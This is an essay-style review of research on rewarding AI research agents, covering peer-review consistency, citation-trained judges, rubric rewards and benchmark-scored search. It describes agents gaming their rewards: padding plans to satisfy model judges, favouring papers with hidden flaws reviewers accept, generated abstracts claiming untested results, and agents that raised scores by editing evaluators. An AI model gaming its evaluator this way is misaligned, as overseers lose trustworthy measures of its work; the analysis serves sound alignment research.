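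In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) compares people who hand research to an AI with a client who hires an expert in a subject the client doesn't understand. The client may ask for something impossible, or hire a confident fraud. Similarly, people who can't tell expert writing on alignment from inexpert writing can't reliably reward the expert kind. Wentworth adds that such a client often doesn't notice the failure, and so doesn't know what to correct on the next attempt. He thinks partial knowledge helps, and advises anyone who hopes to outsource alignment research to learn more about alignment first.

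A reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. As Leike also points out, if people couldn't recognise a solution, someone who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else. This is a good answer to the strongest version of Wentworth's claim. But scientists often take years to convince each other and run new tests along the way, while a reviewer who sets a reward has only the paper and a few hours.

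How well experts judge research may also depend on the kind of research. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith says he is most optimistic about alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods. He hopes that AI systems trained to do this work can help automate the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research. Leike is also wary of conceptual work. The best available measure of progress in it is whether other researchers think it has advanced, and they largely disagree.

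In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) is somewhat reassured that other sciences and research on making AI more capable have the same evaluation problems, because this gives companies commercial reasons to solve them. But he adds that mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and that the solutions may come too late for alignment.

### Two committees for the same paper

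The figure of 77% comes from an experiment that NeurIPS has run twice. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. They revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

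| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 2021 figures count 118 papers as agreement because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

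The conference rejects about three-quarters of its submissions, so two committees drawing lots would have agreed on about 65% of them. The actual figure was 77%, which Leike calls incredibly high given how little time the reviewers spend. Random choices would also have produced about the same figure as the 94% agreement he cites on which papers deserve a talk or other special attention, because nearly all of the 94% consists of papers that neither committee chose. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Reviewers are therefore much more consistent about which papers to reject than about which are the best, and a laboratory that wants breakthroughs needs to know which are the best.

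Some of the disagreement is harmless. When the 2021 organisers asked the people in charge of the disputed papers why the committees had disagreed, 48% of the responses said that the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous.

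Experts can disagree even about papers they know thoroughly. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about a third of the time.

Averaging the scores of more reviewers would reduce the random part of the disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each review score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed harshness or generosity, personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation. In 2021 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. If further committees agreed to the same extent, one committee's average would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the average of a very large number of committees, and averaging four committees would raise this to 0.92.

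Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers for their number of references would agree perfectly. So they compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later, using the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

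Part of this contrast arises because the accepted papers covered a narrower range of scores. Suppose scores and citations followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, and the conference accepted the top quarter by score. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 among accepted papers is two standard errors below 0.15, which is some evidence that reviewers are especially bad at ranking good papers, but weaker evidence than the two observed correlations suggest. Even a correlation of 0.30 would make review scores a weak guide to citations, which are themselves an imperfect measure of value. One rejected paper now has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

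Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was how confident reviewers were in their reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers. Clear writing is worth rewarding, but an agent could learn to write more clearly without doing better research.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

NeurIPS reviewers see finished experiments, but a laboratory could save money by asking experts to judge an agent's ideas before anyone carries them out. In one study, expert reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had people carry out ideas from that study and compared the ideas' scores before and after.

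Forty-three researchers each carried out a randomly chosen idea within topics they had picked. Nineteen ideas came from human experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they handed in their code and a short paper. Then 58 experts, who did not know which ideas came from the AI, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

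| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by 1.88 points on effectiveness and 1.98 overall, while scores for the human ideas fell by 0.05 and 0.63. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower than those of the human ideas on all four, but none of those differences was significant when each idea counted once. Several become significant if all 181 reviews count separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

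An early score is useful as a reward only if ideas that score higher turn out better. For overall quality, the correlation between scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement, the correlation for AI ideas was −0.32. With so few ideas, the true correlations could easily be moderately positive, so these results don't show that early scores are worthless.

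The larger fall for AI ideas is better evidence because it suggests that the early scores fail Prentice's criterion. The AI ideas started 0.8 points ahead of the human ideas overall and finished 0.6 behind, so the same early score meant something different for an AI idea than for a human one. A laboratory that checked its reviewers only on human proposals would have missed this difference.

Si and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the researchers had changed about three details per idea in both groups, so the changes explain little. The reviewers' comments explain more. Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would work and scored the idea on that basis. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed when comparisons with other methods were missing or the method needed a lot of computing.

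One AI idea impressed a reviewer because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an automatic judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made similar substitutions in six projects based on AI ideas and in none based on human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the main result, but they suggest that an agent rewarded for proposals alone might learn to promise expensive studies, because somebody else would have to run them.

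The scores after execution are also expert opinions, from four or five people who spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each review. These reviewers had more information than was available for the first scores because the experiments had been run, but nobody checked whether the projects later proved useful. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models. Newer models might propose better ideas, but it would still be difficult to judge them before they were tested.

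Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, ran a blind comparison of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge reading only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to a search tool did not prevent this. Treating these choices as mistakes assumes that the version the researchers carried out was better, which is plausible but not certain.

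### Judges who have worked on the question themselves

Wentworth's preferred remedy is a client who is also an expert, and one experiment comes close to this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike the data it started with. The agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the submissions, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

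The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. They did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned those ideas too early. In the tabular project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". A second run on the same question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same faults.

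The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The experiment included only two papers, both poor, so it can't show how reliably such graders would recognise a good one. Both graders also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and some minor results interesting, but an agent trained only on a final score of 1 or 2 would not learn which parts of its work those were.

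The agents also received reviews from AI systems while they worked. One of these reviewers saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It was usually milder than the human graders but found many of the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues think this suggests that current models may judge research better than they produce it, which would support Leike. They also admit that a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. They would need to test the reviewer on some good papers too to rule this out.

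The agents' response to these reviews shows a risk of using reviews as a reward. When a reviewer attacked the basis of a paper, the agents narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment, which made the paper more honest but less interesting. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The agents were not being trained on the reviews, but training could reinforce these habits if adding caveats raised the score with less work than running new experiments.

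### What expert reward costs

Si and colleagues paid reviewers $50 per review. They paid the researchers who carried out the ideas $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and covered their computing costs. The payments in the table are calculated from these rates and the average numbers of hours and reviews.

| Judgment | Expert time per paper or idea | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS committee, by Leike's estimate | 12 hours | none |
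| Four or five reviews of a finished project | 3.7 hours | $210 |
| Carrying out an idea, then reviewing it | 107 hours | $2,870 plus computing |
| Grading by the original authors | days | not given |

Leike says OpenAI used about 50,000 human comparisons to train InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. If training a research agent required as many judgments, reviewing finished papers would cost about $10.5 million and take roughly 100 working years. If people also had to carry out each idea, the total would be about $144 million and 3,000 working years. AI agents could carry out some of the ideas, but experts would still have to read the results.

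A large AI company could afford the reviews but might struggle to find enough reviewers. NeurIPS needed more than 8,000 reviewers for its 9,122 submissions in 2021, and 50,000 papers is over five times that number of submissions. Grading by the original authors is even harder to scale, because very few people have spent months on any particular unpublished question.

Leike hopes that AI assistance will make expert judgment cheaper and better. In an OpenAI experiment he describes, criticisms written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. As he notes, the task was not hard for people, so it is unclear how much such help would improve the review of new research.

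### Which mistakes an agent would learn

Random disagreement between reviewers tends to average out over many papers, but a shared preference for a certain kind of flawed paper does not.

Suppose half of an agent's papers are sound, 40% have an obvious flaw, and 10% have a hidden flaw that makes the result look more exciting. Reviewers accept 60% of the sound papers and reject the rest as dull. They accept 10% of the papers with obvious flaws and 80% of those with hidden flaws. After each round of training, the agent produces each kind of paper in proportion to how many of that kind the reviewers accepted.

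| Rounds of training | Sound | Obvious flaw | Hidden flaw | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 42% |
| 2 | 73% | 2% | 26% | 64% |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | 69% |
| 10 | 22% | 0% | 78% | 76% |

At first the reviewers raise the share of sound papers, as the laboratory wants. Once the obvious flaws are nearly gone, over-optimisation begins, and the papers get worse while the acceptance rate keeps rising. Anyone watching that rate would think the training was going well, which is the unnoticed failure Wentworth describes.

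The outcome depends on whether reviewers accept papers with the hidden flaw more often than sound ones. If they accepted 40% of the papers with hidden flaws instead of 80%, more than 99% of the agent's papers would be sound after ten rounds, even though reviewers would still reject 40% of the sound papers. This favours Leike, because reviewers can be quite unreliable and still train an agent well. But there are many kinds of hidden flaw, and the agent needs to find only one that reviewers accept more often than sound work, which becomes more likely the more widely it searches.

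Nobody has measured these acceptance rates for research agents. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence for interesting results, which implies that such flaws exist in human research. Si and colleagues' reviewers were more impressed by the AI ideas before anyone had tried them, but not afterward.

The laboratory in the example could find out by replicating a random sample of accepted papers. About 71% of them would be sound before training and 17% after ten rounds, so even 20 replications would probably reveal the change. At the cancer biology project's prices and pace, those replications would cost about $1 million and take nearly four years, though replicating computational work could be much cheaper and faster.

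## Training on models that predict the scientific community's verdict

Databases already hold the citations of a paper from 2015, so a laboratory can train a model judge on old papers, using their citation counts as hindsight labels. The judge can then score a new paper as soon as an agent finishes it. This removes the wait for citations and most of the cost of expert reviewers. The agent's reward becomes a prediction of how other scientists would receive the work, and that prediction has to stay accurate even for papers that the agent has learned to write because they score well.

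### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built both halves of this scheme: a judge trained on citations, and an idea generator trained on the judge's preferences. They define a paper's potential impact as the sum of its expected citations over all future years:

I(p) = lim (N → ∞) Σ E[c_t(p)], for t from 1 to N,

where c_t(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t. The sum may be infinite, so they compare two papers by the limit of the difference between their running totals. If one paper can expect three citations a year for ever and another can expect two, both sums are infinite, but the first paper still has more impact.

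The labels cover a much shorter period than the definition of impact does. The judge's instructions give the date as 10 December 2025, so a paper from late 2024 had only about a year to gather citations. Suppose one paper gets 50 citations in its first two years and none afterwards, while another gets one a year indefinitely. The second paper has more impact by the definition, but it would take half a century to match the first paper's count.

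The judge is a language model, and its training had three steps.

1. Tong and colleagues took 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. Without this matching, the judge could do well just by picking older papers or busier fields.
2. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, and a pair with 20 and 13 does not. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.
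3. The judge saw the two titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out its reasoning, and picked the paper it expected to have more citations. It made eight attempts at each pair, earning 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one.

The tests presented each pair to the judge twice, with the order swapped, and counted a pair as correct only if the judge was right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%. The table gives the results for the 30-billion-parameter judge.

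| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training | Minimum gap within a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% | 32 citations and 50% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% | 32 citations (12 in mathematics and smaller fields) and 50% |
| Review scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% | Top tenth against bottom tenth |
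| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% | 96 points and 50% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% | 24 citations and 75% |

The gain on biology preprints is nine pairs. On the first test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training, so the trained judge beat it by only 11 pairs in 1,000. The largest improvement, from 5.3% to 61.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, is partly an effect of the scoring. The untrained model's score was so far below 25% that it suggests its answers depended mainly on the order of the papers.

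These were also fairly easy comparisons. In the first test, a paper with 100 citations could be paired only with papers that had 50 or fewer, and a paper with 40 only with papers that had 8 or fewer. Suppose that the judge's scores and the logarithms of the citation counts follow a joint normal distribution, and that the test includes only the 32% of pairs with the widest gaps. A judge that got 83% of those pairs right would get about 68% right across all pairs, and about 62% right among the excluded pairs. Tong and colleagues' thresholds may have removed a different share of pairs, but accuracy on ordinary pairs is almost certainly lower than the reported figures.

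Leakage is another worry, because a language model may have read about a test paper's success in its pretraining text. Tong and colleagues address this well by testing on 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the release of the model they started from. Training still raised accuracy on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%. But they counted the papers' citations in July 2026, when the papers were less than a year old, so the test shows that the judge can predict early attention.

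They also checked whether the judge had merely learned which researchers and topics attract citations. One test used 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, and another used 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points.

### Rewarding ideas by their win rate

The idea generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. During training it wrote eight candidates for each of 4,000 papers. The judge compared every candidate with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and each candidate's reward was its win rate:

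r_i = Σ s(o_i, o_j) / (G − 1), for all j other than i.

Here G is the number of candidates, and s(o_i, o_j) is 1 if candidate i beats candidate j and 0 otherwise. A candidate that wins five of its seven comparisons scores 0.71.

Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, even if all eight ideas are useless. The reward therefore cannot show whether the ideas are improving. The candidates also come from the same model and the same starting paper, so many will be close in quality, and the judge is most likely to get close comparisons wrong. Tong and colleagues used their smaller judge for this step. It has 4 billion parameters and was 77.3% accurate on the first test.

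Three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) compared the trained generator's ideas with those of the untrained version on 200 papers and voted on which would get more citations. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% on a second set of 200 papers published after those used in training. The same voting method picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. These results are useful evidence that the generator did more than exploit quirks of one small judge. But the voting models answered the same question as the judge, also from abstracts alone, and may share its biases.

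Tong and colleagues did not test any of the generated ideas experimentally. They list this as a limitation and suggest carrying out some of the ideas in future work. For now, the claim that the ideas have more potential impact rests on judgments made by language models.

A comparison in the same paper suggests that citations accounted for a modest part of the improvement. When an untrained version of the small judge supplied the rewards, the generator still beat its original version 73.0% of the time on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the second. Roughly two-thirds of the gain over a 50% win rate therefore came without training on citations. The generator may have learned mostly to write abstracts that language models rate highly.

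One of the paper's examples supports this suspicion. The trained generator proposes a way to make a model explore more widely during training, and its abstract includes the claim that the method "achieves a dual improvement" in tests on mathematics, code and science problems, although nobody had run those tests. The untrained generator's abstract also contains invented results, because the instructions were to write an abstract like one in an ordinary paper. According to the paper's summary of the votes, Gemini 3 Pro preferred the trained generator's idea partly because it was "better-branded".

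### Forecasting experimental results

A judge can instead learn from the results of experiments, which are less affected by fashion than citations are. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model two methods for the same task, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked it which would do better on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores. The labels came from published results.

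Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 later pairs, compared with about 52% for the untrained model. A version trained to write out its reasoning before answering was right 48% of the time, which was no improvement. The researchers suspect that the reasoning it learned from was poor, because the untrained model had been close to guessing.

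They also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 of the harder pairs, all about language models. The system got 29 right, and the majority vote of five experts on each pair got 22. Counting only the expert with the best record on each topic raises the experts' score to 27. With so few pairs, the system's lead over the best experts could easily be luck. The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction, much less than a reviewer spends on a paper.

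Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, and researchers rarely publish a new method that performs worse than the old ones, so a judge could do well by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the newer one had. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods also made little difference, although the system slightly favoured longer descriptions.

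The test most relevant to research agents used 35 unpublished ideas, some of them from an AI system, that researchers had carried out for another study. Accuracy fell to 63.6%. Wen and colleagues suggest using the prediction system as a reward for idea generators. At that accuracy, it could help a laboratory decide what to try first, but more than a third of its preferences would be wrong even before any training against it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models, using results from public benchmark leaderboards.

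### Rubrics taken from finished papers

Old papers can also supply a marking scheme. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used language models to extract a research goal and a ten-item rubric from each of 6,872 accepted machine learning papers. The rubric listed what a good plan for that goal should contain. The model in training was given only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model marked the plan against the rubric, and the share of items it met was the main part of the reward. An item counted only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

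The rubric reflects what the original researchers learned, so the copy can use it to grade plans it could not have written. In a study that took 225 hours of expert time, experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. Panels of stronger models also scored the trained model's plans, including those for medical research, 12–22% higher in relative terms.

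But a rubric taken from one paper can penalise a different route to the same goal. One goal, for example, is to find a way to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Its rubric requires trial and error, and a rule that stops the revisions by comparing successive versions. A plan that solved the problem in a single pass would lose marks on both requirements. Goel and colleagues leave judgments of novelty and value to the people who set the goals, so their reward covers only how well a plan serves a given goal.

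Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, combined a rubric with a comparison to a real paper. Their system has separate agents to find a gap in existing work, look for a solution in other fields, and write the proposal. Each agent trained on problems from machine learning papers that appeared in 2026, without access to the papers themselves. The main reward gave equal weight to three scores:

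- a model judge's opinion of the agent's output;
- its similarity to the corresponding part of the hidden paper;
- the overlap between the papers it cited and those the hidden paper cited.

The second score resembles Dai's proposal to reward an oracle for predicting forum posts, and has the same limit. Liu and colleagues also removed the experimental results from the hidden papers, so an agent scored as highly for matching an approach that barely worked as for matching one that worked very well.

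Training raised the three agents' own rewards by about 10 points each, but the score for the finished proposals rose only from 73.5 to 74.6 out of 100. In a blind comparison on 50 papers, human annotators chose the trained system's proposals more often than the untrained system's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Novelty made up half of the final score, and the rewards did not directly measure it, which may explain part of the gap. A laboratory that tracked only the rewards would still have greatly overestimated the improvement.

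### Taste differs between researchers

All these judges are trained to predict a single verdict for everyone. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the choices of particular people. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of proposals, 15 used for training and 10 for testing. Some of them made opposite choices on the same pair.

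Fan and colleagues began with a general model that predicts which proposals turn out well. During its training, a teacher model used evidence that emerged after each proposal, such as results and citations, to revise the written guidance for a second model that was given only the proposal. They then adjusted the general model to each researcher's 15 choices. With test choices weighted by the researchers' confidence, the adjusted model predicted 69.3% correctly in both orders, compared with 68.0% for the general model, a difference of about one choice in 70. When they started from Tong and colleagues' judge instead, the figure was 64.4%.

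In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked eight models what a project should do next. Each of the 80 questions described a recent machine learning project and offered two directions, one recommended by the project's authors and one from a similar paper. The models saw each question twice, with the directions in opposite orders, and chose the authors' direction both times on 45.0% to 67.5% of the questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time, but they saw each question in only one order, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

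Always choosing the direction closer in content to the project description would have matched the authors on 64 of the 80 questions, more than any model did. High agreement could therefore mean only that a model prefers to stay close to the existing project. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choices as correct, and nobody knows which direction would have turned out better. These benchmarks show whose preferences a model shares, but a laboratory needs more than that to use them as a reward.

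### Where ground truth enters

Tong and colleagues train their judge using citation counts as the ground truth for whether it picked the right paper. This training meets all four conditions for scoring an oracle, because a database already holds the answer and nothing the judge writes can change it.

The generator's reward depends only on the judge's forecast of an outcome F, whereas an oracle's score compares its answer with F itself. The forecast cannot be checked against a real outcome unless somebody carries out the generated idea and publishes it.

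| Work | What taught or guided the scorer | What scored new ideas or plans | How the researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Citation counts | The trained judge | Votes by three other models |
| Wen and colleagues | Published benchmark results | The trained judge, as a test only | Experimental results for 35 ideas |
| Goel and colleagues | Rubrics from accepted papers | A frozen model with the rubric | Experts' preferences and other models' scores |
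| Liu and colleagues | Hidden papers without their results | A model judge and two measures of overlap | A model judge and human annotators |

Only Wen and colleagues compared the scores of new ideas with experimental results, and they did not train a generator. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 working research systems and found a similar lack of outside checks. Nine of these ran the whole research cycle by themselves. Only one had an internal check validated by outside evidence, and that system was built before language-model agents existed.

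### Failed ideas are missing from the data

Most failed ideas never become papers, so a judge trained on papers learns much more about how much attention an idea gets if it works than about how likely it is to work. Suppose ideas that join two fields succeed one time in 20 and get 60 citations each when they do, while improvements to existing methods succeed half the time and get 30. A judge trained only on the successes would score the ideas that join two fields higher, even though they average 3 citations per attempt and the improvements average 15.

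Those numbers are invented, but language models do favour ideas that connect separate lines of work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea each time. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were mainly of this kind, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. A generator would therefore give a judge trained on human papers a much higher proportion of these ideas than the judge's training data contained. The human ideas had also passed their authors' own scrutiny and at least some experiments, which the generator's ideas had not.

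This problem affects Wen and colleagues' data less, because every pair includes a method that lost. But even the losing methods were usually good enough for somebody to publish or use as a comparison.

### Fashion and merit

Citation counts reward popular topics and famous laboratories as well as good work, which is partly why Trehan and Chopra reject them as a target. Tong and colleagues' tests on papers by the same professor, and on papers with similar topics, rule out the simplest version of this objection. They acknowledge that these tests cannot remove every bias. They also note that some important papers get few citations at first, and suggest modelling how citations accumulate over time.

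They interpret the judge's success with review scores and online attention as a sign that it has learned something general about scientific value. It might equally have learned what is popular, since popular papers do well on citations, review scores and online attention. One way to test this is to have the judge compare papers that were popular but wrong, such as heavily cited studies that later failed to replicate, with sounder but less cited ones. If it preferred the popular papers, that would show it had learned popularity.

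### Agents that exploit the judge

Goel and colleagues published the clearest case of a research model exploiting its judge. In early experiments, training made the model's research plans much longer. A longer plan is more likely to mention something that satisfies each rubric item, and model judges also tend to give longer answers higher scores. Goel and colleagues fixed this by putting a strict length limit on the plan, but not on the reasoning that came before it. Length is easy to notice and cap, unlike a habit of making weak evidence sound conclusive.

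Other evidence is less direct. Liu and colleagues warn that a single rubric for a whole proposal invites this kind of exploitation, and cite research in which model judges rewarded style or favoured their own output. Ding and colleagues describe an earlier chemistry system, ChemCrow, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

This evidence doesn't show how quickly an agent trained on a citation judge would begin to produce worse research. To find out, a laboratory would need a gold evaluation, such as carrying out a random sample of the agent's ideas from before and after training. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, carrying out and reviewing 50 ideas from each stage would cost about $287,000 plus computing. A sample of that size would be enough to detect a difference of just over half a standard deviation in the reviewers' scores. The experiments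 would also show which of the predicted results occurred.

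## Rewarding research agents for benchmark gains

When a computer can test an idea within an hour, a laboratory doesn't need to forecast how the idea will turn out. For example, if an agent proposes a faster way to train a small language model, a program can write the code, train the model and time the training. The laboratory can then base the reward on the result.

### How a research problem becomes a number

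*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets up two problems in which an agent proposes changes to working code, called the baseline, and receives the changed code's score as its reward.

| | Pre-training task | Post-training task |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Train a small language model from scratch | Teach an existing model to solve maths problems |
| Baseline | nanoGPT, a public training program | GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm |
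| Data | A fixed collection of web text | A fixed set of maths problems |
| Metric | How well the model predicts unseen text | Share of test problems answered correctly |
| Limit | 25 minutes on eight processors | A fixed training time on one processor |

Every idea gets the same data and time, so none can score higher just by using more of either. Comparing an idea's score with the baseline's shows how much the idea has added. The agent must also not be able to edit the evaluator, the program that computes the score, because agents in several of these studies raised their scores without improving their methods.

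The pre-training task comes from a public contest to reach a set level of accuracy in the shortest time. Si and colleagues instead gave every idea 25 minutes and rewarded the accuracy it reached, so that all runs would take equally long. They timed only the best solution. Even in this task, the reward is a close proxy for the contest's measure.

The agent writes its idea in ordinary language. A language model then drafts ten versions of the code change, and the system keeps the first one that fits the baseline. A scheduler finds free processors, runs the experiment and returns the score. In the earlier study that Si led, people spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea.

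An idea whose code fails scores zero, so a good idea that is hard to program can earn the same reward as a useless one. The reward also depends on which model writes the code. The code ran for 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's post-training ideas when Claude wrote it, but for only 42% of the same ideas when GPT-5 wrote it.

### Better averages without better discoveries

Si and colleagues first used the scores to guide a search, without training the agent. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas. Some combined the strengths of earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to differ from what the model had already tried.

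| | Post-training accuracy | Pre-training time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training came from a graduate course at Stanford, where students had the same time limit. The agent's lead of 0.6 points could easily be luck, because 69.4% is the highest score among 500 ideas, and each idea's score was the highest accuracy it reached during training. The pre-training comparison is with the public contest's leaderboard, where the best human solution was about nine times as fast as the agent's.

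Searching still worked much better than generating the same number of ideas without feedback. But of the three models tested, all from 2025, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving as the search went on. The other two stopped improving early.

Si and colleagues then used the same scores as rewards to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. On the post-training task, its average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds. This average counts failed code as zero, and it was still below the unchanged baseline's 48.0%. The best score in each round showed no clear upward trend on either task.

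The model had learned to propose simple ideas that reliably ran. At the start of training on the pre-training task, 51 of its 128 ideas made one of two standard changes, either replacing one normalisation step with another or averaging model weights over time. By the end, 119 of 128 did. The model also spent less time reasoning before it answered. Early in training, the ideas that followed the longest reasoning had been the least likely to run, possibly because they were more complicated.

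Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.50, while a bold one scores 0.70 one time in 20 and otherwise scores zero. Bold ideas average 0.035, so training on the average score favours the safe idea. But a laboratory that tries 128 bold ideas has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that scores 0.70. Researchers need to make a discovery only once, because others can then copy it, so the failed attempts waste only computing time.

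The reward in this example is accurate, but the training still produces the wrong kind of researcher. Si and colleagues tried showing the model its past results, rewarding longer answers, and penalising similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear gains in the first few rounds. They did not test whether the best ideas from the search would work on larger models or other data.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

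In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an alignment research problem that they call outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score progress on it. A weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The question is how much of the strong model's ability this training can bring out.

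The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score with weak supervision − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score).

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. The gap is 20 points. If the strong model reaches 64.6% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 4.6 of those points, a PGR of 0.23. If it reaches 79.4%, the PGR is 0.97. If the gap were five points, the same increase in PGR would add less than four points of accuracy, so a large rise in PGR can mean a small rise in accuracy.

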